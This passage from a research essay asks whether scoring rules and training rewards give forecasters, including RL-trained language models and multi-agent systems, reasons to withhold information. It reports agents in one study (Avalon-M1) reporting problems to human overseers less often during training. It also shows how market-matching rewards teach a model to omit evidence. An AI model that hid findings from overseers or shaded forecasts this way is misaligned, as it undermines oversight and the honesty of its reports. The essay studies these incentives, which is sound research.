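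The effect of one forecaster knowing more is therefore an inference from the payment rule. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two treatments, and both forecasters know that 30% of patients die under the first. One believes that 20% die under the second, but the other has evidence that the true figure is 60%. If both report what they believe, the hospital accepts the more favourable forecast and chooses the second treatment. The better-informed forecaster expects to earn 0.16. If it shared its evidence, its rival would correct the error and the hospital would choose the first treatment. That would halve the death rate but reduce the better-informed forecaster's pay to zero.

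Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove the conflict. An honest report of 60% would bring the average for the second treatment to 40%, so the hospital would choose the first and the forecaster would earn nothing. If the forecaster reports 39% instead, the average stays just below 30%, the hospital chooses the second treatment, which is worse, and the forecaster expects to earn about 0.12. Like the expert in the solar market, the forecaster profits by steering the decision towards the action that others have misjudged.

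The same payment would change the reason for delay in the outbreak example. If two forecasters had identical evidence and always matched each other's forecasts, each would earn zero whether they warned people early or late, so neither would gain by waiting for a more predictable outcome. But suppose only one has the evidence, and its rival would otherwise submit 0.5 at the close. An early warning of 0.5 makes the rival's forecast correct too, so the informed forecaster earns nothing. If it waits until neither the public nor its rival can react and then submits 0.8, it expects to earn 0.09.

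## Do people paid in these ways hold information back?

An incentive to withhold information matters only if people notice it and act on it. When a market price doesn't reflect something traders know, they may have withheld it on purpose, but they may also have been afraid of losing money, paid too little attention, or failed to work out what other people's trades implied. Laboratory markets are the best way to separate these explanations, because the experimenters hand out the private signals and so know what each trader could have revealed.

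### Waiting in the laboratory

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested the theory of substitutes and complements directly. They had participants trade under market scoring rules and varied how the private signals were related, whether people traded in a fixed order or whenever they liked, and whether they reported probabilities or bought and sold securities.

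When people traded in a fixed order, those with complementary signals delayed more, as the theory predicts, and the price took longer to reflect what they jointly knew. They did not bluff more. When people could trade at any time, the predictions failed.

The absence of bluffing is less of a problem for the theory than it must have seemed in 2012, because Gao and colleagues' 2013 results imply that delaying without bluffing is roughly what sophisticated traders should do. The failure in unstructured markets matters more, since most real markets are unstructured. Without the fixed trading order that the theorems assume, a trader who waits can't be sure of trading last.

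The delay differed between the two kinds of signal, which is good evidence that people responded to what they knew, because inattention or trouble with the software should have slowed them down whatever signals they held. But they may not have been trying to keep information from rivals. A complementary signal is also worth little by itself, so a cautious trader who saw almost nothing to gain from an early trade would have waited too.

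Steeley, Schnitzlein and Chelley-Steeley (2026), in *Motive and Opportunity*, looked for patient trading in a market more like a stock exchange. They ran 19 sessions with eight students each, some of whom took part more than once. An asset's value was 100 plus three random numbers, each between −6 and 6. Six students were informed traders, who each learned one of the three numbers. The other two were noise traders, who had to buy or sell a set quantity or pay a penalty. Each student was paid a tenth of their final balance in local currency.

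Foster and Viswanathan's model predicts that traders with unrelated pieces of information will wait for each other. In this experiment two students knew each number, which should have made them race to trade, but they were patient anyway. Informed traders placed 7,672 limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price that stay open until somebody accepts them. They accepted other people's offers only 2,571 times, at a fairly steady rate instead of in a rush at the start. Steeley and colleagues contrast this with a 2005 experiment by Bloomfield and colleagues, in which two traders both knew the asset's exact value and, consistent with the difference theory predicts, traded aggressively from the start.

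The informed traders' choice of offers also hid what they knew. For example, a trader might think the asset is worth 105 when the best offer to buy is 102 and the best offer to sell is 104. If the trader buys immediately at 104, everyone can see that somebody thinks the price is too low, whereas an offer to buy at 102.10 looks like one from an uninformed trader hoping for a bargain.

| Limit order, for a trader who thinks the asset is worth 105 | Average number per informed trader in each trading period |
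| --- | --- |
| Offer to buy just above the best bid, e.g. at 102.10 | 2.1 to 2.9 |
| Offer to buy below the best bid, e.g. at 101.90 | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Offer to sell just below the best ask, e.g. at 103.90 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Offer to sell above the best ask, e.g. at 104.10 | 0.9 to 1.4 |

The first kind of order is the most common, but it doesn't prove that traders meant to hide anything. A trader who buys at 102.10 instead of 104 makes an extra 1.90, so the disguise may just be a side effect of bargaining. The third kind comes closest to bluffing, because these orders lost money on average, judged by the trader's own signal. But even these may be honest, since researchers in related work with the same information structure concluded that people who placed apparently unprofitable orders had changed their estimates after watching others trade.

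### More is missing than delay can explain

In that related work, the price had absorbed an average of less than 12% of the private information by the end of trading, and it converged even less well when the signals were extreme. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, found a smaller shortfall in a much larger sample of 664 experimental markets from five earlier studies. They estimated that prices reflected almost all of the public information held by traders but less than half of the private information.

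The 12% figure is much too low for strategic delay alone to explain. Traders who delay strategically should still use their information before the market closes, and in Kyle's model at least half of it reaches the price by then. Something else must have kept people from trading on their signals or learning from other people's. The rules of that experiment may have contributed, because each trade could be for only one unit.

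Difficulty in reading prices is a likely cause. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) reports that experiments consistently find most people manage no more than two steps of reasoning about what others are thinking. Combining information that is split among several people often requires more. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) describes laboratory markets in which prices had no correlation with the asset's value. Prices settled on norms that had developed within each market and weren't especially volatile. A market can get stuck like this even if nobody is trying to hide information.

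Some evidence concerns sharing rather than trading. In *The Impact of Social Network Structures on Prediction Market Accuracy*, Qiu, Rui and Whinston (2014) ran a randomised laboratory experiment in which some participants received very precise signals, representing insider information. This information brought unusually good results in the market and spread less, as one would expect if people guard their most valuable knowledge, although the pattern doesn't by itself reveal their reasons.

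### Informed traders in real markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know who has private information. *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets* (Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to identify informed traders from their trades alone. The data came from Almanis, a public forecasting site that ran from December 2015 to May 2017 and attracted 2,770 users. The site used LMSR, gave each user 1,000 points and paid out about £70,000 in total, based on how much users increased their balances.

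The method assumes that people stop trading when the price reaches their own estimate. Suppose a trader buys until the price reaches 0.70, then buys again after others push it down to 0.60. That trader seems to have a definite belief and to act on it whenever the price moves away from it. The researchers flagged everyone who behaved this way consistently enough to be statistically significant.

In the 152 markets analysed, they flagged an average of three traders per market, or 7% of participants. Trades by the flagged traders made prices better at distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, while large trades by everyone else made prices worse. In the journal version, Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2024) added that the flagged traders, unlike the others, earned more on average than the theoretical minimum for an informed trader.

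Prices were more accurate, and became accurate earlier, in Almanis markets with two or more flagged traders than in those with one or none. This fits the theory that competition between informed traders moves their information into the price. But the result did not hold up in data from four other studies, in which experts had traded on whether scientific findings would replicate. Bossaerts and colleagues think prices in many of those markets became accurate too quickly for informed people to trade repeatedly and be noticed.

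None of this shows whether informed traders were holding back. A trader who keeps returning the price to the same level is hardly being secretive, but the price at which a trader stops is only an estimate of their belief. Someone who moves the price only halfway to their belief, to save something for later, looks just like someone who dislikes risk or has run short of money. Budgets were not much of a constraint on Almanis, where moving a price from 0.5 to 0.9 cost 241 of a new user's 1,000 points. They were much tighter in the replication markets, and the researchers say this affected trades much as extreme risk aversion would.

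Almanis offers one clear case of people misleading the market for gain. Some users opened several accounts and used them to feed points to a single account, which could then climb the leaderboard and claim a large share of that month's payout. With the site's settings, an account that pushed a price from a correct 0.5 down to 0.1 would expect to lose 77 points, and an account that pushed it straight back would expect to gain the same 77. Unlike an ordinary bluff, this doesn't require fooling another trader, because the same person controls both accounts. Under a plain market scoring rule, that person would gain nothing, since the loss and the gain cancel out. The scheme is profitable when new accounts come with free points and only the top accounts win money. The site's operators removed the offenders case by case.

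The best-informed traders on Polymarket, a much larger prediction market where people bet real money, seem to act quickly. The Jerusalem Post reported on a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and three colleagues, who analysed $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts between 2023 and 2025. They found that about 3% of traders accounted for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer, and that these traders tended to be the first to react to new information. The theory predicts this for news that others are about to learn, because traders gain nothing by waiting. The finding doesn't show how the same people behave when they alone know something.

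Other traders are often slow to correct a wrong price. Galanis describes a field experiment in which researchers shifted prices at random in 817 prediction markets and could still detect the effect after 60 days. Anyone who knew that the old price was better could have made money by restoring it, so the delay suggests that people weren't paying attention or that they believed the new price. Either would make a bluff more likely to succeed.

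### When do contestants submit their best work?

Kaggle runs contests that award prizes to the teams whose programs most accurately predict some outcome, such as which patients will go to hospital. Each time a team submits an entry, a public leaderboard shows its score on part of the test data. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 of these contests, which averaged 894 teams and $30,489 in prizes.

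A team with a much better program has a reason to delay submitting it. After an entry raised the top score by a clear margin, most teams submitted less, but those that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more. A leader who reveals a large improvement early therefore encourages its strongest rivals. If leaders understood this and acted on it, the big jumps in the top score would cluster near the deadline.

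They don't. After the first quarter of each contest, the jumps were spread evenly over time. Entries of all kinds did become more frequent, and about 20% arrived in the last tenth of the contest, compared with 6% in the first tenth. But the increase came from more teams taking part, as individual teams weren't speeding up.

Lemus and Marshall conclude that teams either aren't strategic or don't know in advance which entries will do well. The second explanation seems plausible, because a team has to submit its program to learn how well it does on the hidden data. Submitting also reveals little to rivals, who see the score but not the program. The incentive to hide is therefore weaker here than in a market, where a trade can reveal the information itself.

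An even spread of records could still hide some holding back. If every entry had the same chance of getting a given score, records would become rarer as the contest went on, because each new entry would have more earlier ones to beat. The late increase in entries isn't large enough to cancel this out. The records therefore arrived later than chance alone would predict, perhaps because teams learned as they went along, since their later entries did score somewhat higher, or because a few teams were saving good entries.

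The leaderboard itself seems useful. In a separate trial, Lemus and Marshall set up 44 student contests and gave a randomly chosen half a public leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard drew more entries and reached higher top scores. Halac and colleagues' case for hiding progress depends on contestants doubting that success is possible at all, and that doubt is less of a worry when any program can be improved a little.

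### Who gives away their code?

Contestants give up much more by sharing their program than by revealing its score. In 2015 Kaggle began letting contestants publish code during a contest for anyone to run, change and submit. *To Share, or Not to Share?* (Tausczik and Wang, 2017) examined 25 contests held after the change and found that 10% of participants shared code.

Contestants who were doing well were more likely to share code than those doing badly, except at the very top. About 8% of people between the 80th and 90th percentiles halfway through a contest shared code in the second half, compared with about 4% of those in the top 0.5%. The top 0.5% are the people with a real chance of a prize, so a theory of rank-based pay predicts this drop.

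Other results in the same data fit that theory less well. Contestants did not share less when prizes were larger, although 25 contests are too few to rule out a modest effect. Those who entered a contest with better records on the site shared more. Some contestants near the top also shared, though none should have if prizes were all that mattered. Tausczik and Wang had no data on motives, and they point out that people who share may keep their best code to themselves.

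Interviews provide a little evidence about motives. Cheng and Zachry (2020), in *Building Community Knowledge In Online Competitions*, interviewed 14 Kaggle users and found that experts shared in order to build a reputation. Kaggle encourages this by awarding medals for shared code and useful comments, separately from the contest results. The experts tended to share work that was too abstract for beginners to use. This is not good evidence that they were trying to appear generous while withholding anything useful, because their real rivals are other experts, who can presumably follow the work.

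People sometimes stay silent for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Tausczik and Wang describe focus groups from a German design contest in which people who hadn't joined the discussions said they had ignored everyone else's ideas to concentrate on a clear idea of their own. By contrast, teams competing for the million-dollar Netflix Prize shared code and explained their methods to each other. One of the two teams that reached the target combined the work of 23 earlier teams. As in Stein's model of conversations between competitors, each team could build on the others' ideas, and no team had reached the target alone.

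Merging into one team also removes the conflict, because teammates share the prize. If people hold back mainly from those they compete with, they should talk freely inside a team and less outside it. The Kaggle data weakly support this. People working alone or in small teams were somewhat more likely to publish code in the second half of a contest, and contestants built more on each other's published code when the rules limited team size. Cheng and Zachry cite research in which public discussion fell sharply once teams had formed. However, these are only correlations, and people in larger teams may need less outside help.

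Tausczik and Wang describe a field experiment by Boudreau and Lakhani on the programming site TopCoder, where contestants could not choose whether to share code. In one contest nobody could share, and in the other every submission was published as it arrived. Fewer people took part in the open contest, but they produced better programs because good ideas spread and others improved on them. Sharing is voluntary on Kaggle, and top scores there did not improve more in contests with more sharing. Tausczik and Wang suspect that this is because the best contestants kept their best code back.

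## Do the rewards now used to train forecasting models create the motive?

Unlike a Kaggle contestant who publishes code, a language model in training usually has no rivals reading its work. Its developers ask it about an event, let it research the answer, and reward it according to how close its probability comes to what happened. This can teach the model to withhold information only if it will be rewarded again later, others can learn from its forecast before then, and their learning lowers that later reward.

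### One question, one forecast, one reward

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open model, on 2,113 Polymarket questions that had already resolved. For each question, the model could search the web up to three times, read pages and look up financial data. Filters removed anything published after a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before the question resolved. The researchers also hid the market price. The model then submitted one probability and received its Brier score as the reward.

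This reward gives the model no reason to withhold anything. The episode ends with the forecast, so there is no later reward to protect. No rival reads the forecast, and the reward doesn't depend on anyone else's score. The event is also already over, so the forecast can't change the outcome.

Declining to answer earned the model 0.55, less than the 0.75 it would have earned by forecasting 50% every time. The untrained model answered 79% of the test questions, and the trained one answered nearly all of them.

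Training also reduced the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128 on 265 later questions. Its Brier loss was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about a twentieth of the cost. That loss is still slightly worse than the 0.250 from always answering 50%, and much worse than the market's 0.189.

Other researchers use a similar arrangement. A survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, lists several systems that learn from resolved outcomes. One of them, FutureWorld, trains a model on questions that are still open and rewards it when they resolve. The delay doesn't by itself create a motive to withhold information, but publishing the forecasts could bring back the problem of predictions that change their own outcomes.

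### Is a model competing with its own other answers?

Afifi and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common way to train language models. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in how it researches and reasons. The training program subtracts the average reward for this group of answers from each answer's reward, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

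They sampled eight answers per question, but this example uses four. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and the model answers 90%, 70%, 60% and 40%. The average reward is 0.845 if the event happens and 0.545 if it doesn't.

| Answer | Reward minus average, if it happens | Reward minus average, if it doesn't | Expected difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | +0.145 | −0.355 | −0.005 |
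| 70% | +0.065 | −0.035 | +0.035 |
| 60% | −0.005 | +0.095 | +0.025 |
| 40% | −0.205 | +0.295 | −0.055 |

On a single question, luck decides which answer the training favours. Over many similar questions, the honest 70% gains the most.

The differences for each outcome add up to zero, as peer scores do in a forecasting contest. The resemblance is exact. With $G$ answers and rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$,

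$$R_i-\bar R=\frac{G-1}{G}\left[R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j\right],$$

and the expression in brackets is the peer score. Contestants with peer scores lose by informing their rivals, so GRPO might seem to teach a model to keep quiet.

Comparing each answer with its group's average doesn't create the motive, because the model produces each answer separately and can't see the others. In a group of four, the evidence in one answer doesn't change what the other three earn. The group average therefore serves only as a benchmark for how well each answer did. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *AlphaBet* that, if the answers are independent, subtracting the group average multiplies the average training update by $1-1/G$, where $G$ is the number of answers, without changing its direction. For a group of four, that factor is three quarters.

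The incentive would change if attempts could share evidence, because training would then favour those that withheld it. Suppose one attempt finds evidence that an event has a 90% chance, while the other three would answer 60%. If it withholds the evidence, its expected reward is 0.0675 above the group average. If it shares the evidence and all four answer 90%, its expected reward equals the group average.

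The original version of GRPO can also distort forecasts because it divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the four-answer example, this favours 90% most strongly, at +0.33 compared with +0.31 for the honest 70%. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) showed that the division pushes models towards overconfidence. Ye and colleagues found that it worsened both Brier and logarithmic scores, while the model picked the right outcome about as often as before. An overconfident forecast is misleading, but it still shows which way the model's evidence points. Leaving out the division removes this source of overconfidence.

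### Beating the market as a test and as a reward

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports an "Alpha" for its model, DeepForecaster. Investors use the word for returns above the market's, but here it is the market's Brier loss minus the model's, so it measures extra accuracy, not trading profit. The best version of the model scored −0.012 on 126 Polymarket questions, slightly worse than the market.

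Chai and colleagues calculated Alpha only after training. During training, another language model, which was not given the outcome, graded DeepForecaster's searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes. The grades depended partly on whether the notes preserved evidence for and against the forecast, so this reward encourages a model to write down what it has found.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also uses a profit measure only for evaluation. It calculates what a series of one-dollar bets based on a model's forecasts would return at market prices. Evaluation alone doesn't train a model, but developers who choose between trained versions by Alpha or returns select for whatever raises those numbers.

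Even as a training reward, Alpha would not create a motive to withhold information if the model couldn't influence the market, because subtracting a score that the model can't change leaves the honest forecast optimal. If the model traded, its early trades could inform the people who set the price it would later have to beat. It would then be in Alice's position in the three-move game, and its best strategy would depend on how its information related to the other traders' information.

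*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a market of this kind. Ten language-model agents take turns trading under LMSR at a price they can all see, with three rounds per question, and carry their winnings across 50 questions. But a fixed formula sets each bet from the price and the agent's stated confidence and wealth, so the agents don't learn from their profits when to trade or how much to reveal.

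### Training a model to agree with the market

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, a thesis posted online in June 2026, used market prices as the training target. Small Qwen models received a news summary for each of the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, and forecast the event. Their reward was

$$m\log r+(1-m)\log(1-r),$$

where $m$ is the current market price and $r$ is the model's forecast. This reward is highest when the two match.

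Levy used prices because single outcomes are noisy. A model that correctly gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six still gets a poor reward when the die lands on six. The smallest model's average reward rose from −1.66 to −0.42, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older and larger model. In a separate experiment, models trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy now considers the outcome-based results weaker because the training kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Afifi and colleagues have since trained on outcomes without this collapse.

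Xu and colleagues write that market prices replace some of the variance in outcome rewards with bias. Prices give frequent feedback, but they can contain traders' mistakes, which a model learns to copy. Suppose the price is 50% and a model has good evidence for 90% that traders have missed. Reporting 90% earns −1.20 and reporting 50% earns −0.69. The model learns to leave out the evidence because the reward penalises disagreement with the market. An observer might mistake this for strategic withholding, although the model gains nothing later by keeping the evidence private.

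If traders read the model's forecasts before the price was recorded, the two uses of market prices would create opposite incentives. A model rewarded for beating the price would receive less reward if traders learned from its forecasts, whereas a model rewarded for matching the price would receive more if traders followed its forecasts, whether or not those forecasts were right.

### Forecasts on several dates

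Ye and colleagues trained a model to forecast the same event repeatedly as news arrived. Their training set had 1,028 events and 3,965 combinations of event and date, and they scored each forecast separately when the event resolved. On their main test, this training reduced the Brier loss from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale that runs from 0 to 2 because some questions had more than two possible answers. Training on one date per event reduced it only to 0.668.

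These repeated rewards don't create a motive to withhold information, because nobody else reads the forecasts. In one version, the model writes notes for its own use on later dates, which if anything gives it a reason to record evidence. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) also has an agent return to unresolved questions and learn from how its own forecasts changed.

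AlphaBet's training method provides a second safeguard. It reinforces each forecast using only the reward from the same date, so a gain on Tuesday can't directly reinforce withholding information on Monday.

A hypothetical example shows what would happen without these two protections. A model earns its Alpha on two related questions. On Monday's question, the market forecast is 50%, but the model has evidence for 70%. The same evidence will justify 90% on Tuesday's question, where the market forecast is also 50%.

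| Monday's forecast | Monday's expected reward | Tuesday's expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70%, and traders work out the evidence | 0.04 | 0 |
| 70%, sealed until after Tuesday | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 50%, copying the market | 0 | 0.16 |

If traders can read Monday's forecast, copying the market earns more reward than forecasting honestly for any discount factor above 0.25. Honesty earns more at every discount factor if the forecast stays sealed. It also earns more if training gives Monday's forecast no credit for Tuesday's reward, even when traders can read the forecast.

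### Agents that read each other's work

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that ranks AI agents by their Brier scores and their margin over Polymarket's price. The agents don't trade. Each submits a coded commitment to its forecasts and reveals the forecasts only after the deadline, so rivals can't copy them within a round.

The agents have permanent public records, however, and the site publishes their past forecasts and reasoning. An agent with a useful method could lose its lead in later rounds if rivals adopted the method. Rankings depend on results over many rounds, because Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that reliably detecting a margin of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, or 50 rounds of seven questions. Developers who care about the ranking therefore have some reason to keep their agents' methods private. An agent would learn to withhold its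 method only if its training rewarded its position across rounds.

Agents can also read each other's work without competing. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained up to nine copies of a model to work together as a company. The copies post on a message board and can read each other's full working. They all receive the same reward, based on the group's total, and the training compares whole groups with one another. A copy that shares useful evidence with another copy therefore raises its own reward.

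The agents shared information within the group, but not always with outsiders. As training went on, they continued to refuse harmful actions, but they reported problems to human overseers less often in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting fell because training never rewarded reporting to outsiders, though they didn't test this explanation. If they are right, agents can stop informing people even when they gain nothing from secrecy.

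### Rewards for profit

*Trading-R1* (2025) trains a language model to make trading decisions and bases the reward partly on a stock's later return minus the market's. But the model learns from recorded prices, which its decisions can't move, so it loses nothing by acting on all the information it has.

The same is true of *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), which simulates football betting with separate seasons for training and testing. After each day of matches, the agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its wealth. If the odds are fair and the agent bets in proportion to its probabilities, its expected reward is the expected logarithmic score of those probabilities minus that of the probabilities implied by the bookmakers' odds, so profit in this case is another accuracy reward. The odds come from past seasons and don't respond to the agent's bets, whereas professional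 gamblers have to limit their stakes because large bets move the odds against them.

An agent in this simulation might still learn to bet very little, because the bookmakers' odds include a margin of about 5.3% and every model that Grady and colleagues tested lost money on average. They required at least one bet per day to stop agents from sitting out, but allowed tiny bets. An agent that makes only tiny bets may have no useful information to share, so low activity alone isn't evidence of withholding.

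*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) comes much closer to creating the motive. It trains language models to trade in a repeated version of Kyle's market, where their orders move the price. Rivals can see the total of past orders and respond in later periods. The asset's value changes each period, so information about one period's value is useless in the next. Any later cost of trading heavily must therefore come from rivals' responses to the trading, not from what it reveals about the old value.

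| Training set-up | Later payments | Others can learn first | Effect on the agent's pay | Reason to hold back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One forecast on a resolved question (Afifi and colleagues) | No | No | None | No |
| Matching a market price (Levy) | No | No | None | No |
| Forecasts on several dates (Ye and colleagues) | Yes | No | None | No |
| Bets at recorded odds (Grady and colleagues) | Yes | No | None | No |
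| Shared reward (Zarov and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Raises it | No, a reason to share |
| Trades that move the price (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*) | Yes | Yes | Can lower it | Yes |

Ye and colleagues leave it to future work to give early forecasts credit for later rewards. This would make their agent forward-looking, but it would still have no reason to hold back information unless others could read its forecasts and its reward depended on outscoring them.

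## Do agents that learn by trial and error come to hide what they know?

An agent that would earn more reward by withholding information still has to discover this by trial and error. Researchers have looked for this learning in games where agents can signal to each other and have conflicting interests. The agents were rewarded for food, deals or completed tasks, not for accurate forecasts, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasters.

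### Blue lights near the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, bred simulated robots that competed for food. Ten robots at a time searched a square arena three metres across, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. The food and poison both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see, and doing so carried no penalty.

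A small neural network with 33 connections controlled each robot. The robot's "genes", which were random at first, set the strength of each connection. In every generation, 1,000 robots went through ten trials of 1,200 time units. The researchers picked the 200 with the highest scores and mixed and mutated their genes to make the next 1,000. They continued for 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times.

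In the first experiment, the robots flashed blue light at random, and evolution could not change this. As they became better at finding food and staying there, they gathered around it, so the blue light was brightest near the food. After nine generations, robots were heading towards blue light. A robot that flashed while feeding therefore attracted competitors, and only eight of the ten robots could feed at once.

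In the second experiment, the flashing could evolve too. The light became more informative until generation 16, as before, but then its information content fell sharply until about generation 46. After generation 52, the robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time.

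This case meets all three conditions for withholding information. A robot keeps earning points after it flashes, other robots can see the flash, and it can lose its place when they arrive. Robots that stayed dark while feeding tended to score higher and pass on their genes, so none of them had to work out the advantage.

The robots kept revealing some information because the selection pressure to hide it weakened as more robots hid it. While blue light was a good guide to food, robots followed it closely, so flashing while feeding put a robot at a disadvantage. Once most feeding robots stayed dark, the others responded less to blue light, so a robot that still flashed lost little. Mutation kept producing such robots, and selection was too weak to remove them all.

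Mitri and colleagues tested the role of mutation by cutting its rate to a hundredth of its earlier value for the second half of the run. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%. But the light revealed as much about the food's location as before, because the robots had also become better foragers and more of them were at the food.

Withholding seems a better word for this than deception, which is how Yong (2009) described it in the news article *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. The robots were still slightly attracted to blue light after 500 generations, which would be surprising if the light usually led them away from food.

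A similar limit could apply to forecasters. If rivals learn to ignore an agent because its reports are usually uninformative, an occasional honest report will do the agent little harm.

### Negotiators with nothing to say

The robots' light was informative before they evolved to hide anything. In most later reinforcement learning experiments, agents begin with meaningless symbols, so they have to invent a language before they can withhold information.

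Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained pairs of agents to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew how much it valued each item, but not how much its partner did. The agents took turns proposing a split, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they ran out of turns, neither earned anything. In the version that tested language, they couldn't see each other's proposals and could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols.

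Selfish agents earned the value of their own share, while "prosocial" agents earned the combined value of both shares. To measure what the messages revealed, the researchers trained another program to guess each agent's private values from them. Without messages, the program was right 20% of the time.

| Agents rewarded for | Joint reward without messages, as a share of the maximum | Joint reward with messages | First agent's values guessed correctly | Second agent's values guessed correctly |
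| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Their own share | 77% | 75% | 21% | 25% |
| Both shares | 95% | 99% | 26% | 81% |

The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol. The 2020 survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes similar failures among selfish agents in other games.

Cao and colleagues linked their result to a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver who doesn't know it has to choose a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the sender wants the choice to be higher by $b$. Exact honesty can't be an equilibrium, because the sender would exaggerate. The sender can credibly reveal only which of $N$ ranges contains the number, where

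$$2N(N-1)\,b<1 .$$

If $b$ is 0.05, three ranges are possible, and if $b$ is 0.25 or more, the sender can't reveal anything. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) concludes that giving learning agents a wider channel won't make their communication more precise when their rewards conflict.

But silence may also mean that the agents never invented a language. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* attributes this partly to a joint exploration problem. A speaker gains nothing from using symbols consistently until the listener responds to them, and the listener gains nothing from responding until the speaker is consistent.

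Cao and colleagues' prosocial pairs learned a language, so the agents were capable of it. This doesn't settle why the selfish pairs didn't, because a shared reward makes a language easier to discover as well as more useful. Even in the prosocial pairs, where the first agent had no reason to hide its values, it revealed almost nothing about them because it had become the listener.

### Turning up the conflict

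In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), agents played a game as a sender and a receiver of messages whose interests conflicted to varying degrees. With standard learning methods, the agents learned to communicate when the conflict was only partial, and they communicated more when their interests were closer.

An invented example shows why the degree of conflict matters. Suppose a sender and a receiver each have a target on a circle. Only the sender knows where the targets are, and the receiver chooses a point after reading the sender's message. Each agent loses one point for every degree between the chosen point and its own target. If the receiver learns nothing, both agents lose 90 points on average. If the receiver learns everything, it chooses its own target, and the sender loses one point for each degree between the targets. Full honesty therefore benefits the sender only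 if the targets are less than 90° apart.

Agents can therefore learn a language even when their interests partly conflict. But this result comes from a different game, so it doesn't establish why Cao and colleagues' selfish negotiators didn't communicate.

### When rivals can listen in

An agent may want to inform a teammate without informing a rival. In *Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe and colleagues trained two predators to chase two prey. Each predator had to catch a particular prey, but only its teammate knew which one. The predators could send each other a single number, and in one version the prey could see it too.

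The closer the predators stayed to their targets, the closer their reward was to zero. Their average reward was −64 with private messages, −129 when the prey could listen, and −120 with no messages. The results varied so much that the last two averages are hardly distinguishable. The predators kept using a readable code even when the prey could overhear it.

Sending messages that the prey could overhear may still have been better than staying silent. At the best point in each training run, predators that the prey could overhear averaged a score of −24, compared with −44 for silent predators and −18 for those with private messages. The predators also may not have learned that being overheard hurt them, because the training method adjusted each message using feedback from the receiving teammate's network but not from the prey's.

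*On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) found that teams developed more informative languages when they competed, including when they could overhear each other. However, a team that solved its task received the same reward whether or not the other team succeeded, so a successful team lost no reward if its rival understood its messages.

### Models that already have a language

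Language models already have a language, so their silence is easier to interpret than that of agents that must invent one. Recent experiments suggest that they readily communicate with rivals. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of models claimed shares of a limited supply. When supplies were tight, letting them talk first raised their joint efficiency from 18% to 63%. Cao and colleagues' selfish agents gained nothing from talking, but the comparison isn't exact because both language models had a strong interest in not claiming too much. Without talk, about four in five of the competitive rounds failed because the models' claims exceeded the supply.

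Models may also reveal things they should keep secret. *SocialGym* (2026) includes a party game called Chameleon, in which all players but one know a secret word and give clues that shouldn't help the outsider. Five of the ten models tested sometimes gave the word itself as their clue, and a small one, Qwen3-1.7B, did so in every game. Once caught, the outsider guessed the word in 63% of games where another player had named it, compared with 15% of games where nobody had.

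These two studies tested models without training them on the games, but Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained Qwen3 models to bargain while keeping their own price limits private. The models first learned to hold out for better terms by imitating example negotiations. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then made them close more deals but accept worse terms. The researchers attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly refusing a deal and irrationally accepting one. They didn't measure how much the models revealed about their limits, so we can't tell whether the reward taught the models to conceal them.

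### Paying for secrecy directly

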